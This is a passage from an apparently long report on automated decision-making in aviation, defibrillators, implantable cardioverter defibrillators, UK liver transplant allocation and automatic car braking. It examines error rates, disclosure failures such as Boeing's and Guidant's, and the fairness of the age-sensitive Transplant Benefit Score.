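Coverage of the official reports put much more of the responsibility on Boeing. Euronews (2019) reported the Indonesian finding that nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly if the automated system malfunctioned. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) described Boeing as the catalyst but noted that the investigators had listed nine contributing factors. A year later, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) led with failures by Boeing's engineers,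 deception by the company and errors in government oversight.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), published before the MAX entered service, Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang described the habit of blaming pilots. They studied the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that people continued to focus on human responsibility even as machines took over more of what humans did. As the title suggests, people credit automation when things go well but blame humans when they do not.

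Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the position this puts the operator in. A human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447. French investigators described several causes, including the feedback the aircraft gave its crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the type of speed sensor that froze.

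The MAX supports only part of the argument. Pilots and the public could hardly praise MCAS for safe flights when they did not know about it. But early criticism of the crews did show the tendency to blame the operator, and the aircraft's certification showed something similar. Elish argues that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it leaves the pilot a specified time to take over, so that any remaining failure must be the pilot's. The four-second assumption likewise made pilots the safeguard against faults in MCAS, but they could not learn from the manuals that they had this role.

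The theory less easily explains why the blame later moved to Boeing. Elish discusses one case in which the manufacturer took the blame, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, that the operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, and that it had failed to perform as designed. By contrast, the MAX crashes were news at once, the Lion Air crew knew they had a flight control problem, and MCAS did what its designers had specified for the reading it received. By those criteria, the blame should have stayed with the pilots, as it largely did after Air France 447.

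The second crash probably shifted the blame to Boeing, because it is hard to fault one weak crew or one careless airline when the same system brings down two aircraft from different airlines within five months. Congress then obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, which showed what Boeing's employees had discussed years earlier. Elish allows that an "egregious" product defect can keep blame away from the operator, and MCAS may qualify. But unless "egregious" is defined in advance, this exception could explain any case in which the manufacturer is blamed. The moral crumple zone is therefore more useful for describing the first reactions to an accident than for predicting who will eventually be held responsible.

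### What changed

In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, and would activate only once in response to a false reading. It said pilots would always be able to overcome MCAS with the control column, and that it was also updating its manuals and training. John Hamilton, a senior Boeing engineer, told Congress in October 2019 that the company now understood that pilots wanted more information.

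The House committee also wanted changes to the law. Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. It argued that manufacturers should have to disclose results such as those from the ten-second simulator test.

Some of the wider debate was about cars. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* used the crashes to introduce a warning from Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins, who had studied cockpit automation. They argued that carmakers were repeating aviation's early mistakes by selling automated features without teaching drivers how they worked or where they failed.

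The congressional inquiry spread from MCAS to how the FAA approved Boeing's other designs. Boeing had stopped fitting the 787's wings with copper foil that protected the fuel tanks from lightning, and had built about 40 sets of wings without it before obtaining approval. FAA specialists rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Their managers overruled them a week later, nine days before the Ethiopian crash. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he had not heard of the dispute until the committee raised it that November.

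## Defibrillators that decide whether to give a shock

An automated external defibrillator, or AED, is a portable machine that reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether an electric shock could help. Airports, schools and offices keep them for anyone to use. The makers and sellers of AEDs are open about what the machine does, whereas Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX's manuals. The New Zealand ambulance charity St John tells the public that a defibrillator "will always make the decision to shock if it is required".

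### Reading the rhythm

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, but a shock helps only if the heart has certain kinds of electrical activity. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the lower chambers quiver without coordination. A shock can stop the quivering and give the heart's natural pacemaker a chance to take over. Shocks also work on some very fast rhythms of the lower chambers, but not on a flat line, which doctors call asystole.

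A rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the machine records the heart's electrical signal through them. Its software examines features such as the size and rate of the waves and classifies the rhythm as shockable or not. On the French AED in Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, the standard analysis takes five seconds. Three emergency physicians checked that machine's decisions against the American Heart Association's categories, which come with performance goals:

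| Rhythm | Correct decision | Share the AED should get right |
|---|---|---|
| VF with waves above 200 microvolts | Shock | Over 90% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% |
| Other organised rhythms | No shock | Over 95% |
| Asystole (waves below 100 microvolts for more than 4 seconds) | No shock | Over 95% |

The first figure is a goal for sensitivity, the share of shockable rhythms for which the machine advises a shock. The others are goals for specificity, the share of non-shockable rhythms for which it advises none. Fibrillation with waves of 100 to 200 microvolts falls between the categories and has no goal.

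An untrained bystander could not judge whether to give a shock. *Evaluation Background*, from ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical equipment, explains that typical users know how to give chest compressions but are not qualified to interpret a heart rhythm. They might also be tempted to shock someone who has collapsed but is not in cardiac arrest, or to shock a patient again after the heart has recovered, according to *Reliability of old and new ventricular fibrillation detection algorithms*.

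### Who presses the button

*Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a guide from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, distinguishes two types. When a semi-automatic model detects a shockable heart rhythm, it tells the user to press a button to give the shock. A fully automatic model gives the shock itself.

A bystander can veto a shock by not pressing the button, but has little information to base that decision on. Bystanders can see that somebody is still touching the patient, which is a good reason to wait, but they cannot check the diagnosis. They also sometimes fail to press the button when they should. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 recordings from AEDs used between 2012 and 2014. The machines advised 1,091 shocks, of which 59 were not delivered. In 33 of those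 cases the operator failed to give the shock, in 17 somebody had removed the AED, and in 8 the operator pressed the "off" button.

Zijlstra and colleagues attributed 72% of errors to operators or circumstances, and suggested that fully automatic AEDs might prevent most of them. That looks too optimistic. The 72% is a share of 129 errors, made up of 59 missing shocks and 70 cases of wrong advice. A machine that needed no button press would have avoided 33 of the missing shocks, about a quarter of all errors. It would not have corrected the operator mistakes that led to wrong advice in another 34 cases. The devices themselves caused 35 cases of wrong advice, about as many as operators did.

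### A thousand patients

Suppose that AEDs analyse 1,000 patients in cardiac arrest once each, and that a quarter have a shockable rhythm. A machine that only just met the goals of 90% and 95% would make these mistakes:

250 × (1 − 0.90) = 25 missed shocks

750 × (1 − 0.95) = 37.5 unwarranted shocks

The machines did much better in the recordings that Zijlstra and colleagues examined, with a sensitivity of 99% for VF and a specificity of 98%. The share of patients with a shockable rhythm also matters. It was 18.5% among 140,410 people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital in 2025, according to CARES (2026), an American registry.

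| Shockable rhythms | Performance | Missed shocks | Unwarranted shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Minimum goals | 25 | About 38 |
| 25% | Zijlstra and colleagues | 2 or 3 | 15 |
| 18.5% | Minimum goals | 18 or 19 | About 41 |
| 18.5% | Zijlstra and colleagues | About 2 | About 16 |

The figure may be closer to a quarter for patients whom bystanders reach. In the same registry, bystanders applied an AED to 10,011 people and gave the first shock to 2,552.

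In practice, an AED repeats its analysis about every two minutes. If it misses a needed shock, it may still give one after a later analysis, but the overall chance of an unwarranted shock rises with each analysis.

A missed shock can take away a patient's best chance of survival. An unwarranted one interrupts chest compressions but usually has little effect on a heart that has already stopped. In the Zijlstra recordings, machines wrongly advised a shock 44 times, and only two shocks changed the rhythm. But a shock could throw a normally beating heart into fibrillation, which is probably why the goal for normal rhythm is the strictest.

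It is harder to see why the goals allow twice as many errors with VF as with asystole, when missing VF is the worse mistake. The repeated analysis partly explains this. Whatever the reason, the people who set such goals are choosing which patients bear the risk of error.

The software can misjudge unusual patients. *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2016) describes a fatal case in which an AED gave a pregnant woman unwarranted shocks, probably because it mistook a fast rhythm with small waves for VF. Children also pose a problem. *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of cardiac arrest in children, judged the machines by the general goals because nobody has set goals for children.

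### Software that works during chest compressions

With most AEDs, rescuers must stop chest compressions while the device checks the heart rhythm, because the movement distorts the signal. Each pause stops the blood flow that compressions provide. Much recent research therefore aims to shorten the pauses.

Didon and colleagues tested one solution on 285 patients of the Paris Fire Brigade. After the first analysis, the AED examined the rhythm while rescuers continued compressions and prompted them to stop only if it detected a shockable rhythm. It then checked again on a clean signal. During compressions it correctly classified only 86.5% of asystole readings, but the second check corrected all these errors. Overall, the machine's sensitivity was 94.9% and its specificity was above 99%.

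These figures make the AED look somewhat better than it is. The study included only patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at the first analysis, so it left out anyone whose shockable rhythm the AED had missed at the start. Schiller, which makes the AED, also employs some of the researchers.

Others are training neural networks to remove the distortion. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (2026) reports that compressions reduced a commercial algorithm's sensitivity for VF from 100% to about 72%. A neural network filter raised it to 94%, but with the simplest version of the filter, the algorithm still advised a shock for 1.2% of normal rhythms, just over the 1% that the goals allow. The tests used recordings, and in 2024 Didon and colleagues knew of no AED that used such methods.

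### The defibrillator inside the chest

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) continuously monitors a patient's heart and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Doctors choose its settings in advance, but nobody approves individual shocks, and the patient cannot veto them. The device often acts when nobody else is present, and sometimes while the patient is asleep.

ICDs sometimes shock people who do not need it. According to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a 2025 review, the most common cause is a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers that the device mistakes for a dangerous one. The rate depends on the type of device:

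- In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (2026), 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year. The wire of this device lies outside the heart and veins. Registries of ICDs with a wire just under the skin have reported 6.7% to 8.7%.
- ICDs with a wire running through a vein into the heart usually do better. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* followed patients at one hospital for a median of more than four years. One in eight had a necessary shock, and inappropriate shocks were about five times rarer.

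Better software probably helps. An earlier trial of the extravascular device had a rate of 9.8%, before the maker added a program that ignores signals from the upper chambers. But doctors had also gained experience and were choosing patients differently, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the program alone.

Researchers disagree about how much harm these shocks do. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* describes significant psychological harm. It also cites older studies in which patients with inappropriate shocks were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to die, although a newer analysis of five trials found a higher risk only after a first necessary shock. By contrast, *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation* (2026) reports that such events had no effect on patients' distress over two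 years of follow-up. Only 8% of the patients had received inappropriate treatment, so a severe effect on a few people could easily go unnoticed in the average.

Someone dying of cancer or heart failure may develop the heart rhythm that an ICD is meant to stop, and the device will then give shocks that serve no purpose. A clinician can switch off the shock function without surgery, and doing so does not stop the heart. Many patients seem not to know this. *"That's Like an Act of Suicide"* (Goldstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2008) reports on focus groups with 15 ICD patients, none of whom knew that the shocks could be switched off. In a 2004 study, Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues interviewed relatives of 100 people who had died with an ICD. Doctors had discussed switching off the shocks in 27 cases, and eight patients received a shock in their last minutes. Both studies are small and old, and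 practice may have improved since.

### Guidant, 2005

A manufacturer can also know about a fault that patients and their doctors don't. In 2002 Guidant, then the second-largest American maker of heart devices, learned that one of its ICDs, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, could short-circuit and fail to give a shock. It corrected the design that year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Guidant LLC* (2011), prosecutors charged that in August 2003 the company falsely told the FDA that the changes did not affect safety. New York's attorney general later alleged that Guidant had also kept selling devices made before the correction, The Hospitalist reported.

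On 14 March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died of cardiac arrest. The defibrillator in his chest, a Guidant Prizm 2, had short-circuited. *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (Meier, 2005) states that ten days before Oukrop's death, Guidant had received notice of another patient who nearly died when the same model failed. In May the company told Oukrop's doctors, Robert Hauser and Barry Maron, about the fault. They urged Guidant to warn other doctors, but it refused. It issued a warning later that month, as The New York Times was preparing an article.

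CBS News' *Heart Device Maker Mum On Flaw* reported Guidant's defence that few devices had failed and that replacing them might be riskier than leaving them in. Guidant had told Oukrop's doctors of 25 other failures, and about 24,000 patients had the device, so roughly one in 900 was known to have failed. The defence is a respectable argument against replacing every device, since each replacement means an operation, but a poor one for keeping quiet about the flaw. Hauser and Maron said they would quickly have replaced Oukrop's device had they known, and other doctors could have weighed the risks for their own patients.

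The FDA had some of the information too. Meier (2005) reported in September that Guidant's annual report to the agency, filed that February, showed that the Prizm 2 was short-circuiting about once a month. The FDA treated such reports as confidential, so neither doctors nor patients saw the figures before Oukrop died.

Guidant recalled the Prizm 2 and two other models in June 2005. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, Guidant let doctors implant hundreds of defective units of the other two models after it had stopped shipping them, and told its sales staff to say that "nothing was broken". In January 2011 a judge ordered the company to pay more than $296 million for withholding information from the FDA.

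The new arrangements for disclosure were mostly voluntary. In September 2006 the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body for heart specialists, recommended clearer and faster information about faults and recalls (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, *Guidelines Help Steer Recall Issues*, 2006). Manufacturers had appeared to welcome the draft, but the FDA was more guarded, and Hauser, who had helped write it, said he was not encouraged (Johnson, *Proposed ICD Guidelines Emphasize Transparency*). The manufacturers then agreed on their own format for reporting performance, with one set of figures for all problems and another for malfunctions only. Guidant was among the companies that drafted this format (The Gray Sheet, *AdvaMed posts reporting guidelines*).

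### Campaigns for more machines

The Guidant affair was about a faulty device and the company's silence about it. Hardly anyone seems to have used it to question whether a machine should decide when to shock a heart. That question seems just as rare in public debate about AEDs, where most of the pressure has been for more of them.

In *Public Access Defibrillation* (2016), a reposted statement, the American Heart Association offered to work with manufacturers and legislators to make the machines more widely available. Minnesota's Health Technology Advisory Committee was one of the few cautious voices. In *Automatic External Defibrillators (AED)* (1999), it called for an evaluation of the machines' usefulness, placement and cost before anyone concluded that widespread use was appropriate. Its concern was more about public spending than about the machines' decisions.

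Even poor reliability did not turn people against AEDs. Between January 2005 and September 2014, the FDA received about 72,000 reports of problems with AEDs, and manufacturers began more than 100 recalls (ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016)). The agency proposed a stricter approval process and received 66 comments. Many commenters objected that AEDs had already proved safe and effective, and that the new process would make them more expensive and harder to get. Others blamed failures on expired batteries and poor maintenance. The agency replied in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) that it was concerned about design and manufacturing. Under the old process, companies did not have to report many of the changes that later led to recalls.

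The problems continued in June 2025, when the manufacturer Stryker announced that a circuit board fault could disable some of its HeartSine AEDs. In July 2026, Stryker's *Updated HeartSine Field Action* (2026) also reported a second fault and missing maintenance instructions. Health Canada listed a recall of these models as Type I on 25 November, according to Recall Atlas' *HeartSine® Samaritan® PAD 350P/360P/500P* (2026).

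The lack of opposition is easy to understand, because VF is nearly always fatal without a shock, and before public AEDs the alternative was to wait for an ambulance. There is usually no doctor present for the machine to displace, and giving one patient a shock takes nothing from another. Manufacturers and heart charities want more machines, and nobody has an obvious interest in having fewer. Mistakes are also hard to see, since a family whose relative dies after an AED advises no shock has little reason to suspect that the advice was wrong.

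The usual complaint about AEDs is that people do not use them enough. In 2025, bystanders applied an AED in only 13.9% of the public cardiac arrests that CARES counted, excluding those that emergency crews witnessed.

### Do people know that the machine decides?

Surveys find that many people recognise an AED but know less about using it. In *Gender and age-specific aspects of awareness and knowledge in basic life support*, 97% of about 500 people identified a defibrillator as the device that can save a life with an electric shock. Only 57% knew that anyone may use an AED, 21% thought that only doctors may, and half were willing to use one. Awareness also varies by place. *Factors influencing willingness to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 survey, found 87% awareness, while *Public knowledge and willingness in the use of public access defibrillation* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues,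 2024) found 56% among 1,561 people in the Chinese province of Hubei.

These results don't show whether people know who or what decides to give the shock, and no published survey seems to have included a direct question about it. Even someone using a semi-automatic AED could reasonably believe that the decision is theirs, because the machine typically announces that it "advises" a shock and then waits for them to press a button.

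The closest evidence comes from *Assessing Attitudes and Perceptions of High-Risk, Low-Resource Communities Towards Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, which found that 66% of people would be put off by not knowing how to use an AED and 25% were worried about harming the patient. Some of the 25% may have thought they would have to judge whether a shock was needed. If so, telling them that the machine decides could make them more willing to use it.

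## The score that ranks patients for a liver transplant in the UK

A donated liver can usually go to only one of the hundreds of people waiting for one. Since 20 March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) has ranked many of those people in the UK. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, uses the ranking to choose who is offered the liver first.

Patients on a transplant list have conflicting interests. Even if the TBS predicted survival perfectly, giving a liver to one patient would mean the others couldn't have it, and some of them would die waiting. People therefore have to decide what counts as a good ranking before they can measure how often the formula ranks patients wrongly. Engineers could set a safety target for autoland without deciding whose life mattered more, because everyone aboard an airliner wants it to land safely.

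### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, a computer combines seven facts about the donor with 21 about each patient, including age and the type and severity of disease, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. It then calculates:

TBS = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the same five years without a transplant

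Both figures are averages, because nobody knows when a particular patient will die. Days after the fifth year count for nothing.

Amy, 30, and Brian, 65, are invented patients. Amy would live another 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one. Brian would live another year without a transplant and 12 years with one.

| | Amy, 30 | Brian, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime gain from a transplant | 35 − 3 = 32 years | 12 − 1 = 11 years |
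| Expected survival with a transplant, counted over five years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Gain that the score measures | 1.5 years, or about 550 days | 3.5 years, or about 1,280 days |

Amy would gain almost three times as much life as Brian, but he gets the offer because his score is more than twice hers. The figure of 4.5 years is realistic. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues give it as the average for most groups of patients, about 85% of whom survive all five years. They argue that the score mostly measures how soon each patient would die without a transplant, because nearly everyone does about equally well over those five years.

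### What doctors can still decide

The score applies only to some livers. Those from donors who died after their hearts stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Livers from brain-dead donors go first to patients who could die within days and to some other priority groups. A computer then randomly assigns about a tenth of the livers left for adults on the ordinary list to people with "variant syndromes", which are conditions outside the main categories of liver disease and cancer. It ranks these people mainly by waiting time. The score ranks patients for the remaining livers.

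NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 2,389 transplants that followed an offer to a patient selected by the score, excluding the first wave of Covid. That is just over a third of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

Doctors decide who joins the waiting list and whether to accept an offer. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a centre has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon weighs the risks of this liver against those of waiting for another, but can accept it only for the patient named in the offer. If the surgeon declines, the liver goes to the next patient in the ranking, who may be at another hospital.

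The surgeon can therefore veto an offer but cannot choose a different patient. These vetoes matter a great deal, as only 54% of the livers that entered the TBS ranking went to a patient it named, though some of the others may have been unusable. Centres could compete for livers that everyone had declined, and 777 of those were also transplanted. Among patients who received any named offers, the median number was two, but one patient received 34.

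### How the transplant service chose it

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave priority to the patients in greatest need. Doctors estimated need with the UKELD score, a simpler formula based on a few blood tests. In November 2013, the transplant service set up a working group to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

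The group could have ranked patients by need, utility or benefit, three options that the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, has explained to the public. Most countries rank by need, which puts the sickest patients first, although some of these patients may not live long after the transplant. Ranking by utility puts first the patients who will live longest with the new liver, but more of the sickest die. Ranking by benefit combines the two by subtracting expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one. The group compared all three in simulations and recommended benefit in November 2014. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gained the most years of life.

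The designers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. A patient group objected during the consultation in 2015, three years before the scheme began. "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", it wrote, as quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. It added that young adults might lose their chance of a career and a family while they waited. The service introduced the five-year limit anyway. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why, and noted that the developers were still discussing the limit in 2024 without mentioning its effect on the young.

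The Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant, agreed the rules, and a transplant policy review committee approved them. The service also discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings and gave talks to surgeons, nurses and transplant coordinators, as its *National Liver Offering Scheme* records. Patients already on the list were to get a letter, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, a notice from PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease PSC. In May 2018 the service published answers to patients' questions.

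Unlike Boeing with MCAS, the service told the people most directly affected that the system existed. But it sent the letter in 2018, so it could not reach people who joined the list later, and patients who knew about the score did not necessarily understand how their age affected it.

### The patients who complained

Sarah Meredith joined the list in July 2021 with liver disease caused by cystic fibrosis. By August 2023, aged 31, she had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital and had waited two years without an offer. She told BBC News that her age and her rare combination of conditions were working against her.

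The BBC reported that before the TBS, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. The headline said young people waited four times longer, but the article's figures show only that the gap had almost quadrupled.

The Financial Times published an investigation that November, which Narayanan and colleagues describe in detail. Meredith had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the NHS for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, and used it to see how patients like her scored.

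In the same investigation, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said it was "impossible" for anyone under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill. This was probably an overstatement, as later research found that many younger patients could score high enough, but only when they were much sicker than older patients needed to be.

Critics had already found a different fault in the TBS, which predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter in The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues called for a more transparent formula. During the score's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the designers built separate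 models for the two groups from different data sources. Each model could look sensible alone, so the fault showed up only when researchers ran simulated patients through both.

According to a reader's comment under their essay, other specialists reply that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else the same, should lengthen the predicted survival.

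The transplant service revised the score's estimates in October 2022, partly to correct the disadvantage to patients with cancer. In May 2023 it also stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital. The score still covered only five years.

### The Lancet analysis of 2024

In May 2024 several of the letter's authors published a study of age in The Lancet Healthy Longevity. They took the records of 1,808 patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, added representative synthetic data, and calculated what the TBS would predict. The medians were:

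| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, over five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups were equally ill by the older measure. Their predicted survival differed by 26 days with a transplant and by 598 days without one, so the prediction of survival without a transplant accounts for almost all of the gap in scores. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the list. The researchers also examined the American system and Eurotransplant, which several European countries share, and found that neither prioritised patients by age.

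The study modelled scores rather than counting real offers, but it supports Narayanan and colleagues' criticism. It also points to a cause besides the five-year limit, since the formula predicts that an older patient will die much sooner than an equally ill younger one. This may be partly true, but the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate.

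Counting more years would help younger patients, though perhaps less than the example of Amy and Brian suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* used a longer period and found an average gain of 6.4 years for patients aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 4.9 for those under 30. This method still stops counting at a fixed point, which leaves out some of the youngest patients' later years, but on these figures a longer period would bring the age groups closer together without putting the youngest first.

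### The service's reply

Olive McGowan, the transplant service's chief nurse, told BBC News that waiting was incredibly stressful for young patients, but that there were not enough livers and somebody had to make difficult decisions. She said the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list, so it gave livers to "those who are most in need". The working group had recommended benefit, not need, as the goal, but the score does mostly measure need.

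There is evidence that the new scheme saved lives, at least at first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, some of whom had helped to design the score, reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that mortality on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years. Critics accept much of this finding. The 2024 Lancet study reported that short-term mortality on the list had fallen and that death rates had become equal across the age range. If older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting, offering them more livers corrected that inequality but created another.

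The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's review compares patients who joined the list in different years, and counts those who died or whom doctors removed because their condition had deteriorated:

| Died, or left the list after deteriorating | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

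Between 800 and 1,050 adults join the ordinary list each year, so one percentage point is about eight to ten people. The best year since 2018 was clearly better than any before it, and the worst was slightly worse. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly, so there is no sign that the scheme is wasting livers on patients who are too ill to benefit.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the score. The service began sharing livers nationally on the same day it introduced the TBS, and Narayanan and colleagues think the sharing may explain some of the early improvement. Covid then disrupted transplants. By 2023, 50% more adults were waiting than in 2019–20, according to the British Liver Trust (2023). With so many more people waiting, keeping the death rate near its old level might itself be an achievement. The charity thought the algorithm appeared to be saving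 more lives, but asked the service to explain it more clearly.

### Somebody always loses

Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". This is true as long as livers are scarce, but it doesn't justify keeping a particular ranking. Giving patients with cancer a fairer score also left fewer livers for other patients, and hardly anyone would defend the original error for that reason.

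The harder disagreements are about what the ranking should reward. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients had not caused their illness through drinking, drugs or lifestyle. Many people feel this should matter, although plenty of older patients did not cause their illness either. Narayanan and colleagues point out that no committee would want to set a penalty for drinking. It is easier to agree on a formula that adds up years of life, which can make the moral choice look like a technical one.

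They do not oppose using an algorithm, since thousands of people may need an organ, decisions have to be quick, and the earlier regional system also relied on a formula. Their main objection is that the public never broadly debated the moral principle, for example in a citizens' jury. They suggest collecting better data, adjusting the formula to produce an agreed spread of ages among recipients, or removing age from it. They like the last option least, because what a formula is designed to predict often affects fairness more than which facts go into it.

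Seven patient organisations, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), accepted that fewer people were dying on the list but wanted the scheme to take account of how badly people live while they wait. The score measures only survival, and none of the changes described above would meet this request. One patient described two years of itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Another, who received a liver at 27, had planned to end their life if it got any worse.

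Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for their quality can put disabled people lower in the ranking if the formula treats their years after a transplant as worth less. The patient organisations wanted a different calculation, in which poor quality of life before the transplant would raise a person's priority, but doctors still lack a well-tested way to measure that quality of life.

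### The review of 2025

The transplant service reviewed the scheme in 2025 and surveyed patients and their families from March, as British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) announced. The seven patient organisations asked for a check of the formula by independent experts, a clear public explanation of how it worked, and a review of the weight it gives to age. Their statement gained 103 signatures in one week.

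In September the service presented draft recommendations at two online meetings, one for patient charities and one for patients, donor families and the public. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft, describes a substantial change of direction. A simpler score would rank patients by need, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD, and would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could calculate their own scores and appeal against their priority, and people with certain diagnoses would receive extra points.

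The patient organisations had asked the service to consider counting more than five years of life. Ranking patients by need would avoid the problem because the service would no longer try to measure the gain from a transplant. Amy would not lose priority because of her age, but the decades she stood to gain would not raise her priority either.

PSC Support welcomed the proposals and wanted the appeals process to start immediately. It also complained that the service had not made changes to the scheme that were agreed more than five years earlier. Until a new system had proved fair, it wanted centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors had used that freedom to help patients disadvantaged by the TBS.

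By December 2025 the review was complete. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, told transplant staff that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe co-wrote both Lancet papers criticising the score. The service does not appear to have announced since then that a replacement is in use.

A larger supply of livers could help patients sooner. In July 2026 King's College Hospital carried out the first liver transplant in a pilot programme that assesses and treats donated organs that hospitals would not otherwise have used. According to the hospital's *King's perform the first liver transplant through a new transplantation programme* (2026), the full programme could allow up to 200 more liver transplants a year. The UK has recently averaged about 880 a year from deceased donors, so 200 more would be an increase of almost a quarter. NICE, which advises the NHS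 on treatments, has also recommended a procedure that could make more livers usable. There were 781 people on the list in the service's annual report for 2024–25, and some of them will still be competing for the same liver.

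## Automatic braking and driverless cars

Few people outside transplant medicine had heard of the Transplant Benefit Score before patients complained about it, whereas 93% of people in the 2025 British survey had heard of driverless cars. People argue much less about automatic emergency braking (AEB), which slows or stops an ordinary car when the driver has not reacted to something ahead. Nearly all new cars in Europe and America have AEB.

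### How a car decides to brake

AEB monitors the road with a radar, a camera or both. The radar measures an object's distance and how fast the car is approaching it. Software analyses the camera's pictures to work out whether the object is a vehicle, a pedestrian or something harmless, and whether it is in the car's path. Like TCAS in aircraft, the system calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed, but it has only seconds to act. It first warns the driver, then applies the brakes itself if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently. It brakes without the driver's approval because there isn't enough time for the driver to respond to a request. The driver can usually override it by steering or pressing the accelerator, but has only a second or so to do so.

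Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, and a stationary vehicle is 40 metres ahead. The time to collision is 2 seconds. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to bite and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs:

20 × 0.3 = 6 metres before the brakes bite

20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres of braking

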